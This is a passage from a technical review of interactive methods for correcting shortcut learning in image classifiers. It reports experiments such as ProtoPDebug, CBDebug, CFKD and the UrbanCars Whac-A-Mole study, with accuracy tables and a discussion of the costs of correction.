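| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 | 60.0% | 89.0% |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 79.0% | 95.0% |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.69 | 72.0% | 90.3% |

Improvement was uneven. The sparrow's prototypes moved almost entirely onto the bird, but its F1 score barely changed. A prototype can match a bird without capturing the features that distinguish that bird from similar species. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the average F1 score reached only 0.62 in the earlier version.

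Bontempelli and colleagues needed three corrections for a network trained to distinguish COVID-19 from healthy lungs on chest X-rays. They trained it on 250 positive and 7,390 negative images and tested it on images from other collections. Team members who were not radiologists marked obvious shortcuts such as arms, elbows and areas outside the body.

The uncorrected network classified too many patients as positive, and its F1 score was 0.26. The score rose to 0.55 after two corrections and was 0.54 after the third. By then the prototypes no longer matched any obvious shortcut, so the last correction improved the explanations but not the score. A radiologist could have gone further by marking which parts of the lungs mattered.

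### How "beach" replaced "sea"

Substitution doesn't require the network to learn a new feature. Enouen and Galhotra found it in Post-hoc CBM, the model with named concepts, when they compared ordinary retraining with CBDebug. These were the five most important concepts for each class of Waterbirds:

| Class | Original model | After removal and ordinary retraining | After CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
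| Waterbird | hooked seabird beak, sea, harbor, lake, gull-like body | beach, gull-like body, water, hooked seabird beak, duck-like body | duck-like body, hooked seabird beak, orange wings, orange eyes, orange nape |
| Landbird | olive crown, tree-clinging-like body, forest, olive upper tail, tree | olive upper tail, bamboo, green primary color, tree-clinging-like body, olive breast | olive upper tail, iridescent bill, blue upper tail, olive crown, hawk-like body |

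Ordinary retraining replaced "sea", "harbor" and "lake" with "beach" and "water", and replaced "forest" and "tree" with "bamboo". The new concepts had been in the vocabulary from the start, but the original model gave most of its weight to a few concepts, so it had little need for near-synonyms. After the original concepts were removed, the near-synonyms were the easiest way to recover the lost information, because the training images still paired most waterbirds with water.

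CBDebug left no backgrounds among the five concepts with the largest weights. But "orange wings" and "orange nape" are odd signs of a waterbird, and an ornithologist might object to them in another round. The lists omit concepts with smaller weights, and some of those could still be backgrounds.

Retraining may also undo part of a correction. For PIP-Net, removing the unwanted concepts raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.9% to 74.4%, but ordinary retraining afterward lowered it to 72.5%. These differences are small compared with the variation between sessions, but Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the model can relearn the removed correlations when it trains on the same biased images.

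### The Whac-A-Mole study

Most tests of shortcut correction use datasets with one known shortcut, so they cannot detect substitution. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts in each image, the background and an object beside the car. The task is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Urban cars usually appear in places like alleys, next to objects such as fire hydrants, while country cars usually appear on forest roads, next to animals such as cows.

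In training, the background and the object each match the class in 95% of images. They vary independently, so both contradict the class in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of images. *GRIT* (2025), which uses the same design, reports 10 such images out of 4,000 in each class. A network therefore trains on very few images in which it must rely on the car alone.

Li and colleagues argue that worst-group accuracy is not enough, because it reflects only the groups in which both shortcuts are misleading. They add three gaps, which measure how far accuracy falls from its level on the training mix when the background is unusual, when the object is, and when both are. A correction that narrows the background gap but widens the object gap has made the model rely more on the object.

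*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports these measures for several later methods. The table includes a selection, with gaps in percentage points:

| Method | Accuracy on the training mix | Background gap | Object gap | Gap for both | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.5% | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0% |
| Sebra | 91.9% | −3.8 | −14.8 | −23.2 | 60.3% |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3% | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 88.5% |
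| Peel | 97.3% | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 94.1% |

With standard training, accuracy falls by about 8 points when only the background is misleading and 10 when only the object is, but by 61 when both are. When only one shortcut is misleading, the network can still get the right answer from the other, so a developer who tests one shortcut at a time could badly underestimate the problem.

Sebra's average results fit the Whac-A-Mole pattern. Compared with standard training, it has a smaller background gap but a larger object gap. The object gap had a standard deviation of 8 points across runs, so the larger gap is weak evidence that Sebra increased reliance on the object.

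Peel avoided this trade-off. After standard training, swapping the background for one of the other type changed 22.9% of predictions, and swapping the object changed 18.0%. After Peel, these figures were only 1.0% and 0.3%. Both shortcuts can be corrected with little loss of ordinary accuracy, at least in this artificial dataset. But this version of Peel used a list made by hand, so the result probably depends on someone knowing what to look for.

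Other comparisons point to the same dependence. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) lists a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% for a method called SPARE and 50.6% for another called EIIL, and marks both as using shortcut labels in training or validation. *Peel, Don't Whack* lists both without labels, with accuracies of no more than 32.3% and 25.1%. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed, but much of the earlier success probably came from choosing settings using images whose shortcuts were already known.

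Li and colleagues also found several shortcuts in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test image, the overall accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

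A version trained on images with altered textures, which should make a network rely less on texture, gained 52 points on cartons, so it seems to have relied more on the watermark. But its overall accuracy fell by 17.3 points, less than the standard network's 26.7, although it started lower. The effect on other shortcuts can therefore depend on which images the developer measures.

Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, uses a separate type of image alteration for each known shortcut. It doesn't require labels showing which images contain the shortcuts, but the developer has to know how many shortcuts there are and what kind. Li and colleagues say that no method can correct shortcuts without some prior assumptions about them. In interactive debugging, the expert provides those assumptions, one round at a time if necessary.

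### Three rounds on skin lesions

Pahde and colleagues tracked a skin lesion classifier's reliance on three shortcuts over three rounds of correction. They first corrected its use of skin markers, then band-aids, then rulers. Each time they used RRR and retrained only the network's final layers. They kept the earlier penalties in place so that the corrected shortcuts wouldn't return.

After every round they measured all three shortcuts. They used LRP attribution maps to calculate how much of the relevance fell on each one. They also made a poisoned test set for each shortcut by cutting it out of other images and pasting it into the test images. These are the complete results, in percent:

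| Measure | Shortcut | Before | After skin marker | After band-aid | After ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance on the shortcut | Skin marker | 18.4 | 13.1 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| | Band-aid | 45.5 | 35.0 | 16.8 | 15.7 |
| | Ruler | 24.2 | 21.3 | 16.8 | 8.5 |
| F1 on poisoned images | Skin marker | 61.3 | 61.6 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| | Band-aid | 59.7 | 61.0 | 63.6 | 63.4 |
| | Ruler | 60.5 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 64.0 |
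| F1 on original images | None added | 73.9 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 74.0 |
| Accuracy on poisoned images | Skin marker | 71.8 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| | Band-aid | 71.5 | 72.6 | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| | Ruler | 68.7 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 71.8 |
| Accuracy on original images | None added | 80.1 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 79.9 |

The first correction also reduced the relevance of the other two shortcuts, even though its masks covered only skin markers. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the network may have represented the shortcuts with overlapping features. Correcting one shortcut can sometimes weaken another, which is the opposite of substitution. The band-aids still formed a separate SpRAy cluster after the first correction, but it disappeared after the second.

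Relevance and accuracy did not always change together. The ruler's relevance fell from 24.2% to 16.8% over the first two rounds, but accuracy on images with pasted rulers stayed almost the same. Accuracy improved only when the researchers corrected for the ruler directly. A falling relevance score may therefore be a poor guide to the predictions, and separate tests are needed to confirm a repair.

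In the third round, the skin marker's relevance rose from 12.8% to 14.6%, although the penalty was still in force. This could be the start of a relapse, though the score remained below its original 18.4% and accuracy on images with pasted skin markers didn't fall. The increase could also be chance, since there is only one result per round and no measure of random variation. Or some of the relevance removed from rulers may have moved to skin markers, because LRP distributes a fixed total over the image. The developer would have missed the change if they had measured only the ruler after the third round.

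The gains on poisoned images were modest, ranging from 0.6 percentage points for skin markers to 3.1 for rulers. Accuracy on these images also remained well below the 79.9% on original images. Shortcuts may not explain all of that gap, because a pasted object can cover part of the lesion.

Pahde and colleagues found no new shortcuts over the three rounds, but warn that some might emerge if a developer retrained more of the network. Freezing the early layers limits what the network can learn, though one shortcut can still replace another, since the frozen features may already include the replacement. In one model where only the final weights could change, "beach" replaced "sea".

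### Carrying corrections forward

If the developer drops a penalty after the round that introduced it, the training data will again reward the shortcut. Pahde and colleagues therefore kept every earlier penalty, and ProtoPDebug keeps every forbidden patch. With methods that add corrected images to the training set, such as CAIPI and CFKD, the developer can prevent the model from relearning a shortcut by keeping those images. With CBDebug, it would make sense to include the concepts from earlier rounds whenever the program recalculates the weights. Otherwise, balancing the data for "beach" could make "sea" useful to the classifier again.

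Good features may need protection too. In the X-ray experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues initially left ProtoPDebug's remembering loss off, then turned it on and reduced the weight of some of the usual training losses. They wanted to remove the worst prototypes before refining those that were only partly wrong.

Leaving out the remembering loss lowered the F1 score by 0.11 in the third round and by 0.14 in the fourth. The larger drop in the fourth round suggests that repeated corrections can make the model lose useful features. An expert should therefore mark what the model gets right as well as what it gets wrong, especially if shortcuts are common.

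#### Which shortcut to correct first

In the worked example, the order in which the developer removes the two shortcuts affects only the intermediate model, not the final one. Removing the weaker shortcut first raises accuracy with both shortcuts reversed from 2.9% to only 9.0%, while removing the stronger one first raises it to 28.2%. This favours starting with the strongest shortcut if the model might be used before the work is complete.

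Real networks are less predictable, because their features change during training. *MiMu* (2025) describes an experiment in which a network relied heavily on backgrounds and only weakly on watermarks. It relied less on the background when both were present in training than when the background was the only shortcut. Removing the watermarks first might therefore increase reliance on the background. Pahde and colleagues started with the shortcut that had the least relevance, but they tried only one order, so their results don't show whether a different order would have worked better.

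If the expert has already found several shortcuts, correcting them together avoids part of the problem. ProtoPDebug does this by collecting every rejected patch in a round before retraining. The expert can then spend the next round on whatever shortcuts have replaced them. But if accuracy drops, the developer can't easily tell which correction caused it.

#### Restarting or fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the current model, so it is faster and usually preserves more of what the model has learned. Pahde and colleagues trained their final layers for 10 passes through the data, compared with 150 passes for the original network. Enouen and Galhotra updated all of PIP-Net, but for half as long as its original main training stage. Bontempelli and colleagues describe the ideal update as the smallest change to the network that satisfies the expert's corrections.

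Fine-tuning may not be enough if the network never learned good core features. Retraining from scratch gives it another chance to learn them, provided that the developer applies all the accumulated corrections from the start. But the new network may learn different shortcuts, and its prototypes or internal units may not correspond to the old ones, so the expert has to inspect it all over again. A reasonable compromise is to fine-tune first and retrain from scratch only if the core features remain weak.

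With Proto-RSet, Donnelly and colleagues switch between models instead of retraining. The prototypes stay the same, so the expert's earlier judgements still apply in the next round. But if the next model replaces a removed prototype with another that is also a shortcut, the expert has to reject that one too.

### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when an inspection finds no more shortcuts. ProtoPDebug and the procedure of Pahde and colleagues both use it. The result depends on how thorough the inspection is. In the bird experiment, a prototype passed if the patch in its best-matching image looked right. All the prototypes passed in the third round, even though participants still identified three patches as background. A stricter rule would have required every displayed patch to pass, or a second clean inspection with different images.

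Validation accuracy is a poor stopping rule, since it may be highest before the first correction, as in the worked example. Bender and colleagues propose feedback accuracy instead, for use with CFKD. The expert judges counterfactual images made from the validation data, and the developer calculates:

feedback accuracy = counterfactuals that changed the core feature / all counterfactuals judged

Suppose the expert judges 100 counterfactual images of ovarian follicles. If 30 change the cell layers that define the growth stage and 70 change only the follicle's size, feedback accuracy is 30%. A rise to 85% after another round would suggest that the classifier now relies less on size.

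CFKD runs for a number of rounds that the developer sets in advance, then selects the model with the highest feedback accuracy. An unsuccessful last round therefore does little harm, because the developer can go back to an earlier model. But feedback accuracy reflects only the changes the image generator makes, so it can be high while the classifier still uses a shortcut that the generator rarely changes. It also doesn't measure how well the classifier uses the core feature, so the developer still needs to check the classifier's predictions.

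Developers often have to limit the number of rounds because each one takes people's time. In the bird experiment, each of the ten participants spent 9 to 15 minutes on a round. The second correction removed far fewer background patches than the first, so a third would probably have achieved little. The X-rays needed one more correction than the birds, and a subtler shortcut could need even more. A developer can set a maximum but stop earlier if two inspections in a row find nothing new.

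It may also make sense to stop while a known shortcut remains, if the shortcut will be reliable where the classifier is used. In the worked example, suppose that both shortcuts match the label in a proportion p of future images and that both are reversed in the rest. The second correction improves overall accuracy if

0.841 > 0.958p + 0.282(1 − p)

which holds when p is below about 83%. If the shortcuts will mislead the classifier in more than about 17% of images, the second correction is worthwhile. If they will do so less often, it lowers average accuracy, but it may still be right for a skin classifier if the errors it prevents are missed cancers.

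## What gains have been measured, and at what cost

Most of the large gains come from one round of correction by a simulated expert, usually a program with access to information that a developer would not normally have. Studies with real people are smaller, and most participants were students or lay volunteers rather than specialists.

Several of these studies report average group accuracy alongside worst-group accuracy. Average group accuracy is the unweighted average of the accuracies on each combination of class and shortcut, so a group of ten images counts as much as a group of a thousand.

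### A biologist corrects a plant-disease classifier

The plant study by Schramowski and colleagues is an early case in which a scientist judged the explanations. The task was to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves the researchers had infected with a fungus. They cut small discs from the leaves, laid them on agar, a nutrient gel, and recorded ordinary colour images and hyperspectral images, which cover many wavelengths, including some outside the visible range.

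A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes). This looked too good, because only about half of the infected discs had visible spots. The researchers clustered the attribution maps, much as in SpRAy, and found that the network was recognising infected samples by the agar, which reflected light differently around infected leaves.

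A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers turned this rule into a mask for every image and retrained the network with a version of RRR that penalises gradients in the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. They then tested the network on images whose background they had replaced with a uniform average, calculated either from the areas outside the leaf or from whole images.

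| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced with the average of non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Colour, original background | 89% | 87% |

The correction lowered the score by four points when the agar in the background still indicated the right answer. It raised the score by 6 or 32 points once the agar was replaced, depending on the replacement, so the gain on leaves photographed elsewhere is hard to predict. The colour network still used the background to some extent under every setting the researchers tried. They attribute this to wavelength, since the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on light that a colour camera does not record.

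The biologist gave only one ruling, which covered all the images, and the researchers simulated the rest of the interaction. They also ran a trust study with 106 people, who lost trust in an accurate model when its explanations were wrong. Nobody in that study corrected a model, so it doesn't show whether making corrections restores trust.

### Six students and CBDebug

The six students who tested CBDebug for Enouen and Galhotra each reviewed both PIP-Net, with its image patches, and Post-hoc CBM, with its named concepts. They did this for Waterbirds and for MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the indoor or outdoor setting is the shortcut. The researchers then retrained each model once. These are the average worst-group accuracies:

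| Correction | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | not applicable | not applicable |
| CBDebug, reweighting only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
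| CBDebug, complete | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removing concepts without retraining helped PIP-Net slightly but badly damaged Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this is because Post-hoc CBM used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net. After the students removed the background concepts, Post-hoc CBM had few left.

The largest gain, from 25.8% to 51.9%, only raised accuracy to about the level of a coin toss, which would get about 50% of each group right. The result also had a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions, so it depended heavily on the student and model. Reweighting the images without altering them did slightly better here, although the difference is well within that variation. The gain for PIP-Net on Waterbirds was smaller but steadier, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and it required both the reweighting and the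 altered images.

Average accuracy also rose in all four cases, for instance from 92.3% to 93.7% for PIP-Net on Waterbirds. But the Waterbirds test set shows each class equally often on land and water, so ignoring the background improves accuracy there. Accuracy might drop at a hospital whose new images contain the same shortcuts as the old ones.

### Why ProtoPDebug did well in its own tests

ProtoPDebug either had no effect on PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy or lowered it very slightly. But in tests by Bontempelli and colleagues, it dealt with planted squares after only three corrections and improved a classifier of birds on natural backgrounds.

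The kind of shortcut probably explains much of the difference. One rejected patch can represent every copy of a planted square, but "land" in Waterbirds can be bamboo, forest floor or a tree trunk. A student who rejects some of these patches leaves many others that the network can use equally well. ProtoPDebug also leaves the correlation between bird and background in the training data, so training still strongly favors using another patch of land. CBDebug weakens that correlation directly.

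The networks and procedures also differed. Bontempelli and colleagues used two prototypes per class for a few species, whereas PIP-Net had well over a hundred concepts, and retraining could change all its layers. Bontempelli and colleagues also ran ProtoPDebug for three rounds of correction on the natural backgrounds, while Enouen and Galhotra stopped after one.

Finally, ProtoPDebug was a competing method in this comparison. Enouen and Galhotra had to adapt it to a kind of network it was not designed for, and they may not have found its best settings. No experiment has tested these explanations separately, so the result is weak evidence against ProtoPDebug on the networks and shortcuts it was built for.

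### CFKD and its simulated expert

The biggest reported gains belong to CFKD, in which an expert decides whether counterfactual images have changed the core feature. Bender and colleagues tested it on five datasets:

- **Squares:** drawings in which the classifier must tell whether a small square is dark or bright. The brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- **Smiling:** faces with a watermark that is usually bolder on smiling people.
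- **Blond:** faces that the classifier sorts by hair colour, with gender as the shortcut.
- **Camelyon17:** microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases. The shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** the rat follicles whose size usually matches their stage of growth.

The first four datasets were limited to 1,000 images each, and the shortcut was made to agree with the class in 98% of them. CFKD raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5% on Squares and from 65.9% to 83.9% on the follicles. It beat the other methods on every dataset except Camelyon17, where it reached 78.7% and RR-ClArC reached 81.3%.

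In most of these runs the expert was a second network trained on data without the artificial shortcut, so the scores estimate what CFKD could achieve with a tireless expert who is nearly always right. A developer who had data without the shortcut could train the classifier on them directly. Bender and colleagues also helped the competing methods by giving them perfect labels showing which images contained the shortcut.

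The second network may also have taught the classifier more than how to avoid the shortcut. CFKD still improved accuracy when the researchers removed the correlation between shortcut and class, so they conclude that some of the gain must come from correcting other, unknown shortcuts. RR-ClArC improved accuracy by a similar amount in that test, but only after an extensive search for good settings.

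A person replaced the second network as the expert only on Squares, for one round and with a weaker shortcut. The person's judgements clearly improved the classifier, though less than the network's did. Random judgements reduced its accuracy to chance, so the extra images alone don't explain the gain. But telling a dark square from a bright one is much easier than a pathologist's task of judging altered tissue.

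The gains also shrink when the starting model is better. On Camelyon17, CFKD added 23.4 percentage points to a small network trained from scratch. With UNI, a large model already trained on pathology images, it added 4.6 points when the researchers trained only a final layer and 2.7 when they fine-tuned the whole model. Much of the benefit in the main comparison may therefore be limited to small networks trained on very little data.

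### The 2026 reproducibility study

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a larger comparison of CFKD with four other methods. They present it as a reproducibility study, but it is not independent, because Bender is the lead author of the CFKD paper and Delzer is a co-author. CFKD's scores on the five datasets used in both papers are identical to the first decimal, which suggests that they come from the same runs.

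The study uses two versions of each dataset except the follicles. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the class in 98% of the images of both classes. In the asymmetric version, one class has this imbalance and the other is split evenly. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, so each minority group has only eight training images and two validation images. The test sets are much larger, except for the follicles.

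Two of the methods don't use explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group. Group DRO trains the whole network but gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Both need group labels, which record the class of an image and whether it contains the shortcut, and so do P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. The table shows average group accuracy in percent when those labels are correct:

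| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
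| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Average | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. On asymmetric Camelyon17, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2% with CFKD. Delzer and Bender could not tell from the counterfactual images what had gone wrong because they were not experts in pathology.

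The experimental design put DFR at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining on images the classifier has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. That usually left DFR with 32 images, and in most cases the classifier already labelled all of them correctly, so DFR had almost no errors to learn from. On the follicles, DFR had 372 images and came within 1.2 points of CFKD, a gap that could easily be chance with only about 150 test images.

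#### When nobody has labelled the shortcut

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with group labels from SpRAy. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, even though they knew what the shortcut was. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they outlined the clusters by hand. On Blond, SpRAy's plots often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. On Camelyon17, SpRAy picked out a few images with a black bar. The background colours and black bars might also be real shortcuts, but they weren't the ones the researchers were trying to label.

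Averaged over the five datasets, RR-ClArC's score fell from 79.1% with true group labels to 75.8% with SpRAy labels. P-ClArC fell from 77.6% to 74.3% and DFR from 69.6% to 65.7%, while Group DRO lost less than a percentage point. CFKD, which needs no group labels, averaged 85.0%. These averages leave out the four datasets where SpRAy failed, so they understate the loss from using its labels.

Label quality doesn't explain some of the changes well. RR-ClArC scored higher with SpRAy labels than with true ones on symmetric Squares (86.8% against 79.6%), although the two sets of labels were almost the same. On the follicles it dropped to 68.8%, which is worse than no correction.

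#### Choosing a model with two validation images

The likely cause is how the researchers chose between models. For every method except CFKD, they picked the settings that gave the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a minority group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points.

Suppose the validation set has two images from a minority group. A model that correctly classifies 30% of the group's images has a 9% chance (0.3²) of getting both right. A model that correctly classifies 80% has a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) of getting at least one wrong. If the developer tries hundreds of settings, some poor models will probably have perfect scores, and some good ones will be thrown out.

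Choosing a correction by its validation score can miss the one that works best on the test images. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, correcting right after the first layer scored best on the validation images, but correcting halfway through the network scored best on the test images. For RR-ClArC on Smiling with SpRAy labels, the 20 models with the best validation scores varied widely on the test images. One of them nearly matched the result with true labels, but there was no reason to pick it based on the validation scores.

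Methods with fewer settings leave less room for this kind of mistake, which may be why Group DRO's results were steadier. CFKD avoided the problem by using mostly default settings and selecting models by feedback accuracy. But the second network supplied that feedback too, and a real expert in its place would have to judge the validation images as well as the training ones.

### Gender classification with simulated feedback

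*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) compared CAIPI, RRR and a combination of the two on 1,830 photographs of individual people, half labelled male and half female. In each iteration, a program simulating the user selected five images and marked everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant, using outlines that came with the dataset.

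They tried 22 combinations of method and settings. The table shows the uncorrected network, the version of each method that paid least attention to the background, and the version with the highest accuracy:

| Method | Share of attribution on the background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74% | 74.6% |
| CAIPI, least background | 58% | 66.1% |
| RRR, least background | 64% | 72.4% |
| Combination, least background | 49% | 72.2% |
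| CAIPI, highest accuracy | 70% | 75.4% |

Accuracy fell in 20 of the 22 cases, by up to 11.7 points. The best result was less than one point above the uncorrected network, a difference of at most a couple of test images. Accuracy could have fallen because the network stopped using a shortcut, as with the sugar beet leaves, or because the correction damaged the network. There was no test with altered backgrounds. The masks also treated clothing as relevant, so they did not correct stereotypes based on clothes.

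The study does support selecting confidently classified images when using RRR or the combined method. Images that the network classified correctly with over 90% confidence always gave higher accuracy and less attention to the background than uncertain ones. This fits the skin classifier, which was most confident about the pictures whose patches misled it. With CAIPI alone, confident images usually shifted attention toward the person but lowered accuracy.

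Satriani and colleagues also report fairer errors. Women made up 53.8% of the misclassified people before correction and 52.0% after one version of CAIPI, which is a small change. Another version brought the split closer to even while the classifier's attention to the background increased, so the gender split and attention to the background don't seem closely linked.

### What the corrections cost

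#### The expert's time

CFKD is simple for the expert but needs many judgements. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactual images for each of 1,000 training and validation images, or 4,000 pairs per dataset. Lay people needed six seconds to tell a bird from its background. At that rate, judging all the pairs would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, and a specialist comparing tissue images would surely need longer.

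Judging parts or concepts takes much less time. The three rounds of the bird experiment by Bontempelli and colleagues took 4.5 to 7.5 hours of people's time in total, mostly because ten people answered the same questions. One person could have done all three rounds in well under an hour. A session with Proto-RSet took about half an hour.

A general rule takes the least human effort, if the images allow one. The biologist's single decision about the background applied to every leaf image because the researchers could separate leaf from agar. Someone still has to produce the masks, and Satriani and colleagues point out that precise outlines are unrealistic in practice. They suggest testing boxes or rough markings instead.

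#### Computing time

The computing costs in Delzer and Bender's study were modest because the datasets were so small:

| Method | What the developer needs | Computing for one run |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | Group labels for a balanced subset | A few passes through the subset |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all images | Hundreds of passes, sometimes over 1,000, but never more than two hours |
| P-ClArC | Group labels for a representative sample | Usually seconds to find the direction, then one or two minutes of fine-tuning |
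| RR-ClArC | Group labels for a representative sample | Sometimes over 200 passes, each 10% to 100% slower than normal |
| CFKD | A yes-or-no judgement on each counterfactual image | Training an image generator and producing thousands of images; the most expensive |

Finding good settings takes computation beyond that of a single run. RR-ClArC needed a long search on every dataset, and settings that worked on one version of a dataset could fail on the other. P-ClArC also needed a search, but each attempt was quick. A thorough search for CFKD would have taken too much computation, which is one reason its failure on Camelyon17 remained unexplained.

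#### Lost accuracy

Corrections often lower accuracy on images that still contain the shortcut. The sugar beet classifier lost four points. In another test by Schramowski and colleagues, a classifier recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph, and its accuracy on five kinds of object fell from 78% to 73% after correction.

Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on how often the shortcut will be missing. For the sugar beet classifier, let q be the share of future images in which the agar gives no clue. The correction loses 4 points on the other images and gains 32 on these, according to the test with the larger gain, so it pays off on average if

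32q > 4(1 − q)

which holds when q is above about 11%. With the smaller gain of 6 points, q would have to be above 40%.

A model can improve on minority images without losing accuracy on the majority. On Squares, Delzer and Bender could plot how each model classified every combination of square and background. On the symmetric version, Group DRO gained accuracy on minority images partly at the expense of the majority, but P-ClArC and RR-ClArC corrected many of the minority images with no loss on the majority.

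### Repeated rounds with real experts

Studies in which a specialist corrects an image classifier over several rounds seem to be very rare. The plant biologist gave one ruling, and the six students and the person who judged the squares each did one round. Satriani and colleagues ran multiple rounds, but with a program in place of the user.

The studies that went further used other kinds of people. Lay volunteers judged the birds over three rounds, members of the research team who were not radiologists corrected the chest X-ray classifier, and Pahde and colleagues chose the three skin-lesion shortcuts themselves. The bird experiment used ten new participants in each round, so nobody saw how the network had responded to their own corrections.

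## When the model learns the expert's mistakes

A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training images that don't hold for new ones. Corrections are training data too, so a model can also overfit to the expert who supplies them. This can happen in three ways:

- The model fits the marked images but not others. The correction changes how it treats the pictures the expert marked and leaves the rest much as they were.
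- The model inherits a wrong belief. The expert is mistaken about what matters, and training spreads the mistake to every image.
- The developer chooses among several rounds using a score that the same expert supplies. The winner is the model that agrees best with the expert, whether or not the expert is right.

More marks from the same expert can stop a model from fitting only the marked images, but they may entrench a wrong belief.

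### Learning from two explanations

A large network can lower its gradients on a few masked pictures without changing much elsewhere. This may be why three masks made no difference when Bontempelli and colleagues planted coloured squares in photographs of birds. In *Learning from Exemplary Explanations*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2023) reduced the expert's work further, to choosing one good explanation and one bad one.

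Their explanations come from GradCAM, which builds an attribution map from the activity of a late layer. For each training image, the program multiplies the image by its map and measures how far the result is from the same product for the good example (d₁) and the bad example (d₂). Training then adds this penalty to the classification loss:

penalty = Σ max(d₁ − d₂ + 1, 0)

The penalty for an image is zero once its product is closer to the good example than to the bad one by at least 1.

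Hagos and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays from four categories, with 3,200 training images. A program, rather than an expert, picked the two examples. It used existing masks from radiologists to find the maps that covered the largest and smallest share of the relevant area. After training, the average share covered rose from 0.685 to 0.705, but accuracy fell from 95.0% to 91.0% overall and from 92.5% to 85.5% on COVID-19 cases.

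Hagos and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss. The original network may have been exploiting the marks, text and timestamps in many of the X-rays, or the two examples may have been a poor choice. They did not test the network on X-rays without those marks, which would have helped tell the explanations apart.

Poorly chosen examples are harmful because the method compares images pixel by pixel. A map can score well by highlighting the places that mattered in the example patient, even if the disease is somewhere else in the new patient. The improvement in the explanations is also doubtful, because the score measures only how much of the relevant area a map covers. A map covering the entire X-ray would get a perfect score.

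### A blocked removal in a skin-lesion classifier

Donnelly and colleagues found a possible wrong belief while using Proto-RSet to clean up a skin-lesion classifier, a process they call "non-expert refinement". The classifier used 21 prototypes to sort images from the 11,720-image HAM10000 dataset into seven kinds of lesion. The researchers identified ten prototypes that either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%.

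Proto-RSet blocked the tenth removal because no choice of the remaining weights would have kept the training loss within the limit. To check whether the block was justified, the researchers deleted that prototype by hand, recalculated the set of good models and repeated the other nine removals. Test accuracy fell to 57.9%.

The researchers may have been wrong about the prototype. A vector from a deep layer can carry information about a wider area than the highlighted patch, such as the edge of the lesion or the skin around it. A dermatologist might have seen something useful there.

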